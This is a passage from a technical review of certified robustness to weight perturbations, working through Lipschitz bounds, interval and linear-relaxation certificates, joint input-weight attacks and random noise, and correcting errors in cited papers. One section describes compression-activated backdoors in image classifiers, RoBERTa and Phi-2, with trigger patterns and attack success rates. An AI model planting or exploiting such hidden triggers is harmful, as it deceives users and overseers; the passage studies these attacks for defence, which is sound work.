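| 1 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.130 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 | 0.112 |

No weight change that flipped the class was smaller than the formula predicted. The results for layers 4 and 5 are a close test, since the changes that flipped the class there were 6% and 7% larger than predicted. The evidence for layers 1 to 3 is weaker, because the three penalty strengths left wide gaps between the sizes tested. In layer 2, for example, no change between 0.126 and 0.654 was tried, and the retraining that flipped the class overshot to a margin of −15.17. A smaller class-flipping change in layers 1 to 4 wouldn't have contradicted the theorem, which is about a single target output.

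The second experiment compared retraining with the Lipschitz bound on a ten-layer linear network of width 32, with no activation functions. Evans and Tanner changed the label of one training point and retrained on all 1,000 points, penalising movement away from the original weights. They did this for each layer separately, and for layers 1 to k together. The total change in the weights fell as more layers could move. When only one layer could move, the change was largest for the first layer, dropped sharply for the second, then rose gradually before falling again at the last.

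No weight change was smaller than the Lipschitz bound, and the bound followed much the same trend across layers. The paper concludes that the bound is much closer to the change actually needed than its worst-case growth with depth would suggest. This is encouraging, but the network is a favourable case because it has no activations, so the downstream map is a single matrix and K is its exact spectral norm. Part of the remaining gap must also come from the requirement that retraining keep the other 999 points correct, which the bound does not include.

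The formula for K needs care in nonlinear networks. Evans and Tanner use the spectral norm of the product of the later weight matrices, and state this formula for any activations with Lipschitz constant 1. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) identifies the same quantity as the Lipschitz constant of the network without its nonlinearities, and multiplies the norms of the individual matrices to get an upper bound.

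A small ReLU network shows the difference. Suppose one layer outputs (0.2, 0.5) from an input of length 1. The next matrix has rows (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1), and the last has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The logits are (1, 0.5), with a margin of 0.5. In the product of the two matrices, the 5 and the −5 cancel, which leaves a spectral norm of 1 and a supposed radius of 0.354. They don't cancel in the network itself, because the neuron with the −5 is off. Lowering the 0.2 by only 0.12 gives logits of (0.4, 0.5) and flips the class. Multiplying the two matrices' spectral norms instead gives K = 10 and a valid radius of 0.035, below the true radius of 0.098. Evans and Tanner repeated the ten-layer experiment with ReLU and tanh activations. If they used the same formula there, the bound in those plots is unproven.

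### Compression and the pruning test

Evans and Tanner's larger experiments use networks with a planted backdoor. An image with a small white square is classified normally until someone compresses the network, after which it is assigned a class the attacker chose. A small compression was often enough to trigger the backdoor. Reducing the last layer of a VGG16 image classifier from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 96%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. Pruning 5% of the weights of the language model RoBERTa raised the attack's success rate from 1% to nearly 100%. Rounding to 8 bits triggered the backdoor in most of the image classifiers, but VGG16 on CIFAR-10 required rounding to 4 bits. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much weight change the prediction for a particular input can withstand.

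For low-rank compression of the last layer, the effect on the margin has an exact formula. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and compression to rank k drops all but the k largest. For the top two classes, c and j, dropping the rest lowers the gap by

Σ σᵢ (uᵢ,c − uᵢ,j)(vᵢ·z), summed over i > k.

In one network, dropping a single piece lowered the margin of a clean image from 19.24 to 14.90. The same edit lowered the margin of an image with the white square from 8.21 to −8.53, which changed the predicted class. Because the weight change was identical in both cases, its norm alone does not determine whether the class changes.

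The pruning test applies the Lipschitz bound to a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and a single image with a margin of 2.55. Evans and Tanner estimated L at about 564, pruned the smallest weights in increasing proportions and checked when the class changed:

| Weights pruned | Size of the change | √2·L·size, as printed | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
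| 11% | 0.0168 | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

According to the theorem, the class cannot change until the third column reaches 2.55, which happens between 10% and 11%. In the experiment, the class changed at 17%.

The 11% row is inconsistent. With a size of 0.0168, the third column should be 13.4, not 5.40. The size is also larger than the one at 12%, which is impossible because pruning 12% removes all the weights that pruning 11% removes, and more. The printed 0.0168 is probably a typo for 0.0068, which would fix both problems. Either value puts the row past the threshold, so the comparison still holds.

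Dividing the margin by √2·564 gives an implied radius of 0.0032. The change that flipped the class, 0.0914, was about 29 times larger. This doesn't mean that the bound is 29 times too small, because pruning is only one direction in which the weights can move. Some other change of size 0.004 might flip the class, and nobody searched for one. (Random noise is a different case again, which a later section covers.)

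The paper's statement that any sparsity below 11% is safe is also slightly too strong, because the table supports safety only up to 10%. The size grows from 0.0020 at 10% to about 0.0068 at 11%, so it passes 0.0032 somewhere in between. The threshold also does not carry over to other networks. Across repeated training runs of the same kind of ResNet18, pruning 10% gave an average attack success of 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points, which suggests the backdoor was already active in some runs and dormant in others.

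Anyone who already has the pruned weights can run the pruned network on the image, as Evans and Tanner did, and see whether the class changes. A weight-space radius is more useful when the change to the weights is not yet known, as with a future compression or a hardware fault. In those cases, it matters a great deal that the radius is valid for every possible change within the ball.

### What an estimated L can prove

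Evans and Tanner describe the ResNet18 result as a provable threshold under their assumptions. The theorem is proved, but the value 564 is an estimate. It is the largest singular value of the Jacobian with respect to the weights, computed at the trained weights. The theorem needs a bound on how far the logits move for every weight change within the radius, which the largest Jacobian norm anywhere within that radius would provide. The norm at the trained weights may be smaller than that maximum, so the implied radius may be too large.

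CLEVER's sampled slopes have the same weakness for inputs. The value of 564 may also be too low for a second reason, because its computation stops power iteration after about ten rounds. The computation also approximates the derivatives by finite differences.

The argument for using the Jacobian is that a small enough weight change leaves every ReLU on or off as it was. The logits are then a smooth function of the weights, and the Jacobian describes how they change to first order. But the paper doesn't check that a change of size 0.0032 is small enough, and a ResNet18 has many ReLUs that could switch.

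A single neuron switching on can make the estimated radius too large. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron to the running example, with a sum of −0.01 and a weight of 10 into class 2. The neuron is off, so the logits are still (0.8, 0.6) and the Jacobian with respect to the first-layer weights still has norm 1, which implies a first-layer radius of 0.141. But changing the new neuron's own weights by 0.031 in the direction of the input raises its sum to 0.021. This adds 0.21 to the second logit, and class 2 wins with 0.81. The implied radius was therefore more than four times too large. A valid L has to count the neuron's outgoing weight even while the neuron is off, which gives L ≈ 10.05 and a radius of 0.014.

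Even when no neuron switches, weight changes in different layers still multiply each other. In the original running example, with both matrices free to move, the Jacobian norm is √2, which implies a radius of 0.1. This happens to be just below the true radius of 0.1003, but the rigorous calculation, which includes the product term, could certify only 0.0967.

The ResNet18 threshold may still be right. At 10% pruning the change was 0.0020 and the margin didn't move. The value 0.0032 can fairly be called a first-order estimate of the safe radius for one image. A sharper estimate needs only one backward pass, to compute the gradient of the gap between the top two logits with respect to all the weights. The estimate is the margin divided by the length of this gradient. It replaces √2·L with the sensitivity of that gap, as the row difference did earlier.

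Evans and Tanner are more careful with the language model Phi-2, describing the Jacobian version of their exact formula as a sensitivity tool, not a certificate. The formula suggests that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones, and that compression from rank 2560 to about 1900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the validation samples they considered, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows compression only to about 2100. Such estimates apply only to the weights they were computed for. When they reduced one layer in every block of a backdoored Phi-2 to rank 2000, its accuracy on clean questions fell from 87.5% to 55%, while a control model stayed at 91%.

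Getting a valid L for a large network is hard even in the one-layer case, because the downstream map is itself a network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Their AutoLip algorithm computes an upper bound automatically, but the bound can be very loose.

### A certificate for single layers

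A certificate can also be computed without a Lipschitz constant. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the logits directly when every weight in one layer may move by up to ε. The vector z entering that layer is known, so each neuron's weighted sum moves by at most ε‖z‖₁. If the resulting range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear there. If the range includes zero, the method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. Carrying these lines through the later layers gives a lower bound on the predicted class's logit and an upper bound on every other logit. A bisection search then finds the largest ε for which the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds.

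They compared these radii with a fault sneaking attack, which alters one layer so that chosen images change class while other images keep theirs. On a ten-layer MNIST network the two compare as follows:

| Layer | Certified change per weight | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The method's bound is exact for a single image in layer 10, since no ReLU follows it. The ninefold gap there probably arises because the attack must also leave the classes of other images unchanged. Between layers 10 and 7, the certified change shrinks about 4,000-fold, while the attack size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues take the shared downward trend as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. They may be right, but they also say that their linear bounds loosen with every layer they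 pass through, which seems to account for most of the 4,000-fold drop.

To handle changes in two layers, the extended method passes on a range for each neuron instead of a single value. The printed formula for the lower end of that range has a plus sign where it should have a minus. For the last layer of the running example, with ε = 0.1 and no change in the first layer, it gives a lower bound of 0.8 + 0.14 = 0.94 on the first logit. The logit can actually fall to 0.8 − 0.14 = 0.66, which matches the corrected formula. The error doesn't affect the radii in the table, which come from changes to one layer at a time.

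## Joint bounds computed layer by layer, and what joint attacks find

Rounding moves every weight in a network a little at the same time. A certificate that limits the total length of the weight change is an awkward fit for this. In a network with 110,912 weights, moving each one by 0.001 gives a change of Euclidean length 0.33, so the certificate would need a radius of at least 0.33 to cover it. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead give every input coordinate and every weight its own budget. Each input entry can move by up to ν, and each weight in layer k by up to εₖ. ("Non-singular" is their word for robustness to both kinds of change at once. It has nothing to do with invertible matrices.)

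### Error propagation through four layers

Their worked case is a four-layer network, W₄σ(W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x))), in which only the input and the second matrix change. Let Rₖ be the largest row sum of absolute values in Wₖ. If every entry of a layer's input moves by at most t, every entry of its output moves by at most Rₖt. The error then builds up as follows:

1. The input change moves each first-layer sum by at most νR₁. The ReLU doesn't enlarge it.
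2. In the second layer, two errors add up. Changing the weights moves each sum by at most ε₂‖z₁‖₁, where z₁ is the clean output of the first layer. The error from below also passes through the changed matrix, whose row sums are at most R₂ + d₂ε₂, where d₂ is the number of entries in a row. The total is η = ε₂‖z₁‖₁ + νR₁(R₂ + d₂ε₂).
3. The third layer multiplies this by R₃.
4. By the row-difference argument used earlier, the gap between classes c and j moves by at most ηR₃‖w_c − w_j‖₁, where w_c and w_j are their rows in W₄.

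The term νR₁d₂ε₂ depends on both budgets and vanishes if either the input or the weights stay fixed, so adding a pure input bound to a pure weight bound would omit it.

The paper's version of step 4 contains a mistake that doesn't affect the result. It subtracts the error magnitudes of the two logits. If the final weights are 1 and −1, this difference is zero, but the gap between the logits changes by twice the incoming error. The next line of the derivation replaces the difference with ‖w_c − w_j‖₁, and the appendix derives the same result correctly using Hölder's inequality.

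### The theorem for all layers

The general theorem lets the input and all L weight matrices change. For a predicted class c and a rival j, write D for ‖w_c − w_j‖₁, with the rows taken from the last matrix. The theorem limits how far the rival can gain on the predicted class to τ + ζ, where

τ = ν (D + 2d_Lε_L) · (R₁ + d₁ε₁)(R₂ + d₂ε₂)…(R_{L−1} + d_{L−1}ε_{L−1})

ζ = D · Σ εₖ ‖h*ₖ₋₁‖₁ Rₖ₊₁…R_{L−1} + 2ε_L ‖h*_{L−1}‖₁, summed over k from 1 to L − 1.

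The first term, τ, is the effect of the input change on the network with perturbed weights. The second, ζ, is the effect of the weight change on the clean input. The vector h*ₖ is meant to be the largest output that layer k can have under the weight budgets, and h*₀ is the input x. To compute h*ₖ, the theorem adds the full budget to every weight, except in the first layer, where it subtracts the budget from weights that multiply negative input entries.

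To certify a prediction, compute τ + ζ for every rival class and check that it is smaller than that rival's gap. In the running example, with the same budget ε for all eight weights, the condition is

2ν(1 + 2ε)² + 5.6ε + 5.6ε² < 0.2.

The exact limit is easy to find here. The worst input and weight changes together lower the margin by 2ν + 5.6ε.

| Input budget ν | Certified budget per weight | True limit |
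|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0345 | 0.0357 |
| 0.01 | 0.0307 | 0.0321 |
| 0.05 | 0.0164 | 0.0179 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The bound does well on two layers and two inputs, but it gets worse quickly as the network grows. Tsai and colleagues trained the 110,912-weight network on MNIST, with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. Suppose R₁, R₂, R₃ and D are each 5, and both budgets are 0.01. Then τ alone is about 26, so the theorem can't certify anything unless the margin exceeds 26. Much of this comes from the first layer, where each row has 784 entries, so a budget of 0.01 adds 7.84 to the row sum.

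### Raised weights are not always the worst case

The definition of h* needs a closer look. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on weight changes alone, argues in its appendix that raising all the weights maximises the 1-norm of every layer's output. The argument is that a ReLU output is never negative, so raising a weight that multiplies it can only raise the sum. This is correct for a single layer with a fixed input. But if the layer below has also changed, its larger output can be multiplied by a negative weight and lower the next sum.

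A three-layer network with a single input of 1 shows the problem. The first-layer weights are (1, 1) with a budget of 0.5, the second-layer weights are (1, −1) with a budget of 0, and the two output weights, one per class, are both 0 with a budget of ε. The input doesn't change, so τ = 0. The output weights are equal, so D = 0, which leaves only the last term of ζ. Raising both first-layer weights by their full budget gives (1.5, 1.5), and the second layer then computes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The printed bound is therefore zero, which would mean that the gap cannot change.

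But the first-layer weights can also move to (1.5, 0.5). The second layer then outputs 1, and output weights of ε and −ε produce a gap of 2ε.

That example starts from a tie, so strictly it doesn't break a prediction, but an example with a slightly larger network does. The input and first layer stay the same. The second layer now has ten neurons, nine with weights (1, −1) and one with weights (1, 1), and still has no budget. Class 1 has an output weight of 1 on the tenth neuron, every other output weight is 0, and the output layer's budget is 0.1. The nine neurons output 0 and the tenth outputs 2, so the logits are (2, 0) and the margin is 2.

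For this network D = 1 and R₂ = 2, so the first-layer term is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. With raised weights, the nine neurons still output 0 and the tenth outputs 3, so the last term is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. The total of 1.6 is below 2, so the theorem certifies the prediction. But first-layer weights of (1.5, 0.5) give all nine neurons an output of 1, while the tenth still outputs 2. If class 1's output weights then fall by 0.1 and class 2's rise by 0.1, the logits become 0.9 and 1.1, and the prediction changes to class 2.

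The appendix of the joint paper first derives a valid bound in terms of the actual outputs of the perturbed layers. The only error is in the last line of the proof, where h* replaces those outputs. The replacement is safe in a two-layer network, because only the first layer's output appears, so the figures for the running example are still correct. It is also safe if every weight from the second layer upwards is non-negative after raising, but trained networks normally have weights of both signs.

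(The companion paper has another slip to watch for when implementing it. Its general definition of the layer error uses the largest column sum of each later matrix, whereas its single-layer theorem and its proofs use the largest row sum. For a second-layer matrix (1, 1) the column version gives 1 and the correct value is 2.)

### A repair with intervals

An upper limit on each neuron's output, computed from intervals, is a sound replacement for h*. Suppose an output h from the layer below lies between a and b, with a ≥ 0, and a weight w lies between p and q. Then wh lies between min(pa, pb) and max(qa, qb). Adding these limits over the incoming weights gives an interval for the neuron's sum, and replacing any negative endpoint with zero gives an interval for its output. The sum of the upper endpoints of the layer's output intervals is at least the 1-norm of its output, so it can replace ‖h*ₖ‖₁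 in the theorem with no other change.

In the three-layer example, the first-layer outputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the second layer outputs at most 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The repaired bound is 2ε, which is exactly what perturbing the weights can reach. In the ten-neuron network, the upper ends of the ranges add up to 9 + 3 = 12, so the last term becomes 2.4 and the total is 3.4. This exceeds the margin of 2, so the repaired bound no longer gives a false certificate.

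Carrying the intervals through to the output makes the theorem's formula unnecessary. For the running example with clean inputs, computing an interval for each logit certifies a budget of 0.0351 per weight, slightly more than the theorem's 0.0345. Treating the difference between the two output rows as a single uncertain row gives 0.0357, which is the true limit.

### Weights as uncertain quantities

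Interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, but it loses information at each layer. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) work through a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers and fixed weights, in which each input can move by 2. Interval propagation bounds the output between −56 and 32, while the true range is −33 to about 18.9.

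One cause is the wrapping effect. A rotation by 45 degrees turns a square of possible values into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. A second rotation by 45 degrees widens the box by another factor of √2, although the two rotations together map the square onto itself. After ten such layers, the box is 32 times as wide as the square. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) point out that intervals are therefore far from optimal even when a network has only linear activations. They adapt two older kinds of arithmetic that avoid the problem and give precise results in the linear case.

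Linear relaxation keeps more of the information. For each neuron, it computes two linear functions of the uncertain quantities, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In Xu and colleagues' small network, working backwards from the output with these lines lowers the upper limit from 32 to 24.3.

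Weng and colleagues' certificate for single layers works this way, and only its ReLUs need relaxing. Xu and colleagues generalised it by describing a network as a computational graph whose starting points include the weight matrices as well as the input. Any starting point can be uncertain, so the same program covers input changes, weight changes and both together.

If two layers change, or the input and a later layer, the network multiplies one uncertain quantity by another. A linear function can't follow a product exactly. Take again w between p and q and h between a and b. Since (w − p)(h − a) is never negative,

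wh ≥ ph + aw − pa.

The right-hand side is linear in w and h, so it can serve as a lower bound. It falls short of the product by exactly (w − p)(h − a), which is at most one interval's width times the other's. This gap is tiny when the intervals are narrow, but the interval for h widens from layer to layer, so the same weight budget loosens the bound more in later layers.

A second valid lower bound is qh + bw − qb, and the choice between the two can matter a great deal. If w lies between −1 and 1 and h between 0 and 2, the smallest possible product is −2. The first bound reduces to −h, which has a minimum of −2, whereas the second has a minimum of −4.

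The backward calculation also depends on the signs of the weights. To find a lower bound on the output, the method uses a neuron's lower line if the weight multiplying it is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), which extends the linear-relaxation method CROWN to weights that lie in intervals, notes that this rule fails when the interval includes zero. Many trained weights are close to zero, so even a small budget produces many intervals that include it.

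The ten-neuron network shows how much the method matters when computing the largest possible output budget, with the first-layer budget held at 0.5 and the input and second layer fixed.

| Method | Certified output budget |
|---|---|
| Theorem as printed | 0.167 (false) |
| Theorem with the interval repair | 0.042 |
| Intervals on the difference of the output rows | 0.050 |
| Linear relaxation of the same difference | 0.091 |
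| True limit | 0.091 |

Intervals lose almost half of the true limit because they treat the ten neurons as unrelated. The nine neurons reach their largest output when the first weight is 1.5, and the tenth reaches its smallest when the same weight is 0.5. Linear relaxation writes all ten outputs in terms of the same two first-layer weights, so it can't combine these two cases. It is exact for this network, but not in general.

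The other constraint is how much computation and memory the bounds need. A forward calculation must store a coefficient at every neuron for every uncertain quantity, which is up to 110,912 per neuron in the MNIST network of Tsai and colleagues. The backward calculation needs only one set of coefficients per class. Of the useful versions that Xu and colleagues describe, the one needing the least computation uses intervals for the hidden layers' ranges and calculates the final bound backwards. They used their weight bounds to train a small network with a provably flat loss, but did not report how many predictions stay the same when weights change.

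### Verification under weight uncertainty in 2026

The newest certified rates come from a different representation, the star set. It describes the possible values at a layer as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear inequalities limiting the coefficients. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) applies star sets to weight changes, taking the directions from the uncertain weights. For one input and one changed layer, the set at that layer is exact. Later ReLUs and changes to several layers require a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every possible value.

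Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (*NNV3*, 2026) built this method into a general verification tool and tested it on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 1024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons, or about 1.6 million weights. They changed one layer at a time and let each weight move by up to 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the layer's range of weights. These are the largest rounding errors for 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits. They compared the method with two older ones on 100 test images, one from Weng and colleagues and one from the weight-only paper of Tsai and colleagues.

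ModelStar certified at least as many images as either of the other two methods in every comparison. With a budget of 0.2% on the fourth layer, it certified 69 of the 100 images, while the method of Weng and colleagues certified 13. Since the certificates share one budget, no single rounding of that layer to 8 bits can change the class of any of the 69. It is unknown whether the other 31 are robust, because certification may have failed due to the approximation and not the network.

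This is a considerable improvement, but still far from certifying a quantised model. Real quantisation usually rounds all the layers, and these tests changed only one. ModelStar can handle changes to several layers and to the input at the same time, but Tumlin and colleagues give no certified rate for either case. They also say that wide layers, or several changed layers, make the star sets much larger and the linear programs slower to solve. The method covers rounding of the stored weights but not rounding during low-precision arithmetic. The tool also doesn't support attention yet, so it can't certify transformers.

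In their comparison of verification tools, only NNV3 is listed as supporting weight changes, although Xu and colleagues' library has been able to bound outputs under such changes since 2020. NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for its exact or conservative analysis. It runs the network on thousands of random samples and estimates a set that contains the output with high probability. In a test on an object detector, it guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the output for a new input from the same distribution would fall in the set with probability at least 99.9%. The set can still miss the rare worst case that a certificate is supposed to cover.

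### The joint attack on MNIST

Tsai and colleagues didn't measure how many images their theorem certifies. They used it to design a training loss and then attacked the trained networks. The loss is

classification loss + α · (largest τ) + β · (largest ζ),

where the maxima run over the wrong classes. The τ term penalises sensitivity to the input and the ζ term penalises sensitivity to the weights. Because ζ contains the faulty h*, the penalty can be too small, but this doesn't affect the accuracies they measured under attack.

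The attack extends projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to search for adversarial examples. It starts from the clean input and the trained weights. At each step it computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to both, and moves every input entry by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any entry or weight that has left its budget back to the edge. The experimenters recorded the accuracy after 100 steps, repeated this for a grid of input and weight budgets, and summarised each network by the area under the resulting accuracy surface.

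The comparison covers six networks, all with the 128-64-32-10 architecture, ReLU activations and no biases. The workshop version of the paper, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), prints the scores:

| Training method | Training settings | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | classification loss only | 12.18 |
| Weight Perturb | α = β = 0.25, both budgets 0.01 | 15.07 |
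| Joint Input-Weight Perturb | α = β = 0.02, weight budget 0.02, input budget 0.3 | 17.74 |
| Adversarial training | attacked inputs, budget 0.09 | 20.37 |
| Adversarial training with ζ, version 1 | attacked inputs, budget 0.08, β = 0.0003 | 21.51 |
| Adversarial training with ζ, version 2 | attacked inputs, budget 0.03, β = 0.005 | 25.23 |

Adversarial training, which replaces the training images with attacked ones, made the network more robust than the standard network to input changes but less robust to weight changes. Weight Perturb improved robustness to input changes only slightly. The paper concludes that testing only one kind of change can give a false sense of security, and the results for adversarial training support this well.

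The case for the joint penalties is weaker than the paper suggests. Joint Input-Weight Perturb scored 17.74, below the 20.37 of plain adversarial training, although the paper reports that all three networks trained for joint robustness clearly beat the other three. The best network beat adversarial training by 24%, but it trained on much weaker input attacks, with a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.09. The paper gives no result for plain adversarial training at 0.03, so some of the gain may come from the weaker attacks rather than the penalty. Version 1 is the fairer comparison because its budget was 0.08, and it beat adversarial training by about 6%. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of that size would hold with a different random seed.

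The settings printed for the Weight Perturb baseline include the τ penalty and an input budget, so despite its name, it was already a form of joint training.

Tsai and colleagues say they use a penalty on the weights instead of attacking them during training because the attack and the training would both adjust the same parameters. That makes such training awkward but not meaningless, and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat losses, does something similar. In the weight-only paper, they tried training against weight attacks and found that it didn't produce robust networks, while their penalties worked better. On the same MNIST architecture, combining a ζ-type penalty with a penalty on the size of the weight matrices roughly doubled the area score under a 200-step attack on the weights. The network trained this way also lost only a third as much accuracy as the standard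 one when they rounded the weights to 2 bits.

### Why surviving an attack is not a certificate

The joint attack may miss a change that would alter the prediction. The accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of images that are both correctly classified and safe, and the area scores are upper limits too. A stronger attack could lower all six scores, perhaps by different amounts, which could change the ranking.

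The ten-neuron network is a good test because a change that flips its prediction is already known. With a first-layer budget of 0.5, an output budget of 0.1, and enough steps to use both in full, the joint attack lowers both first-layer weights from 1 to 0.5, since lowering either one reduces the score of class 1. The difference between the two weights stays at zero, so the nine neurons stay off. Because these neurons output zero, their output weights have zero gradient and never move. In the output layer, the attack can change only the tenth neuron's weights, which go to 0.9 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2. The final logits are 0.9 and 0.1, so class 1 still leads by 0.8.

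The successful change, in which class 2 wins by 0.2, moves the two first-layer weights in opposite directions. The gradient at the starting point does not point that way. A random starting point might help, but the published attack always starts from the trained weights.

Step size also limits the published attack. With 100 steps of 0.0005, it can move a weight by at most 0.05, so it leaves part of the permitted range unsearched at any larger weight budget. Linear relaxation needs no such search. At an output budget of 0.09, it rules out every combination of first-layer and output weights at once, including those that no gradient leads to.

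## Random weight noise compared with worst-case perturbation

A certificate has to cover the most damaging weight change of a given size. The programming errors of an analogue chip are random, and in a network with millions of weights they almost never point in the most damaging direction. A prediction can therefore withstand random noise with a norm a thousand times its worst-case radius.

### The length of the noise and its effect on the margin

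Suppose each of P weights receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squared length of the noise vector u is a sum of P terms that average σ², so the length is close to σ√P. With 11 million weights, the length varies by about 0.02% from one draw to the next.

Suppose each of the network's P weights receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let u be the vector of this noise and g the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. To first order, the noise changes the margin by g·u, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. This has no separate factor of √P because the contributions of individual weights have random signs and mostly cancel. A worst-case change of the same length, about σ√P, points directly against g and lowers the margin by about σ√P‖g‖₂, which is √P times the standard deviation under random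 noise.

The ResNet18 that Evans and Tanner pruned has about 11 million weights, and their test image had a margin of 2.55 and an estimated safe radius of 0.0032. For typical noise to fit inside that radius, σ can be at most

0.0032 / √11,000,000 ≈ 0.000001.

The first-order estimate allows far more. With their value of 564 for L, the gradient of the margin has length at most √2·564 ≈ 798. Requiring three standard deviations to fit inside the margin gives

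σ ≤ 2.55 / (3·798) ≈ 0.0011.

This is about 1,100 times larger, and noise at that level has a length of about 3.5. The ratio between the two limits is √P/3, so it grows with the size of the network.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case weight perturbations in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moved its roughly 7 billion weights a total distance of 251 but lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark only from 0.88 to 0.80. The score fell to 0.45 at σ = 0.005 and to zero at σ = 0.006. When they instead used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

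### What the first-order estimate leaves out

The value 0.0011 is an estimate, not a guarantee. Its largest omission is curvature, because second-order effects and neurons switching on or off can push the margin in the same direction in every draw. The running example has a margin of 0.2 and a margin gradient of length 2, so the three-standard-deviation rule allows σ up to 0.033. Suppose we add 1,000 hidden neurons with zero incoming weights and a tiny negative bias, each feeding class 2 with weight 1. These neurons are off, so the logits and the gradient stay the same.

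Noise on the incoming weights turns about half of these neurons on. Their outputs are never negative and average about 0.4σ each, so together they raise the second logit by about 400σ. At σ = 0.001 the rise is 0.4, twice the margin, and the network predicts class 2 almost every time. The first-order estimate put the tolerable noise level 33 times higher.

The estimate also covers only one rival class at a time. The ResNet18 has ten classes, so any of nine rivals could overtake the predicted class. Each rival passes the three-standard-deviation test, since every gap is at least 2.55 and has a slope of at most 798. But a Gaussian variable falls more than three standard deviations below its mean 0.135% of the time, so the nine rivals together could cause failures in up to 1.2% of draws.

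A user who needs rarer failures has to lower σ. One failure in a million per rival requires 4.75 standard deviations, which reduces the limit on σ from 0.0011 to about 0.0007. The reduction is small for so much extra safety, but this calculation assumes that the errors have Gaussian tails.

### A probabilistic guarantee from spectral norms

A bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, can turn the estimate into a proof. Take a ReLU network with d layers, no biases and inputs of length at most B, and let Uᵢ be the change to the weight matrix Wᵢ. If ‖Uᵢ‖₂ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d in every layer, then

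‖h(x; θ + u) − h(x; θ)‖₂ ≤ e · B · Π · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂,

where Π is the product of the layers' spectral norms and e ≈ 2.718.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂ + ‖Uᵢ‖₂, which is at most (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ‖₂. It also adds a new error of at most ‖Uᵢ‖₂ times the length of the clean vector entering the layer. Over d layers, the product of the (1 + 1/d) factors is less than e.

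The bound holds for any weight change that meets the condition. Randomness comes in through the size of Uᵢ. For a Gaussian noise matrix with at most h rows and h columns,

Pr(‖Uᵢ‖₂ > t) ≤ 2h · exp(−t²/(2hσ²)).

Let q be the failure probability the user will accept. Adding this bound over the d layers and setting the total equal to q gives

t = σ√(2h · ln(2dh/q)).

With probability at least 1 − q, the noise in every layer has spectral norm at most t. As long as t also meets the condition on ‖Uᵢ‖₂, the prediction is then safe if

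√2 · e · B · Π · Σ t/‖Wᵢ‖₂ < m.

One draw of the noise covers every input of length up to B whose margin m satisfies this inequality, while the first-order estimate needs a new gradient for each image.

Neyshabur and colleagues set q to one half. That is enough for their purpose, a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a network's error on unseen data by studying randomly perturbed copies of it. A chip designer would want a much smaller q. With q = 1%, the running example gives:

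| Method | Largest σ | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | 0.0050 | yes |
| Noise inside the worst-case radius of 0.0967 | 0.0216 | yes |
| First-order estimate | 0.043 | no |

The second row uses the fact that a Gaussian vector with eight entries is shorter than 4.48σ in 99% of draws. With so few weights, the worst-case radius gives the better guarantee.

The spectral bound needs wide layers to pay off. In a square layer of width h, the Frobenius norm of the noise is about σh, but its spectral norm is only about 2σ√h. At width 1,000 these are 1,000σ and 63σ. (The tail bound is looser, giving 170σ for ten such layers at q = 1%.)

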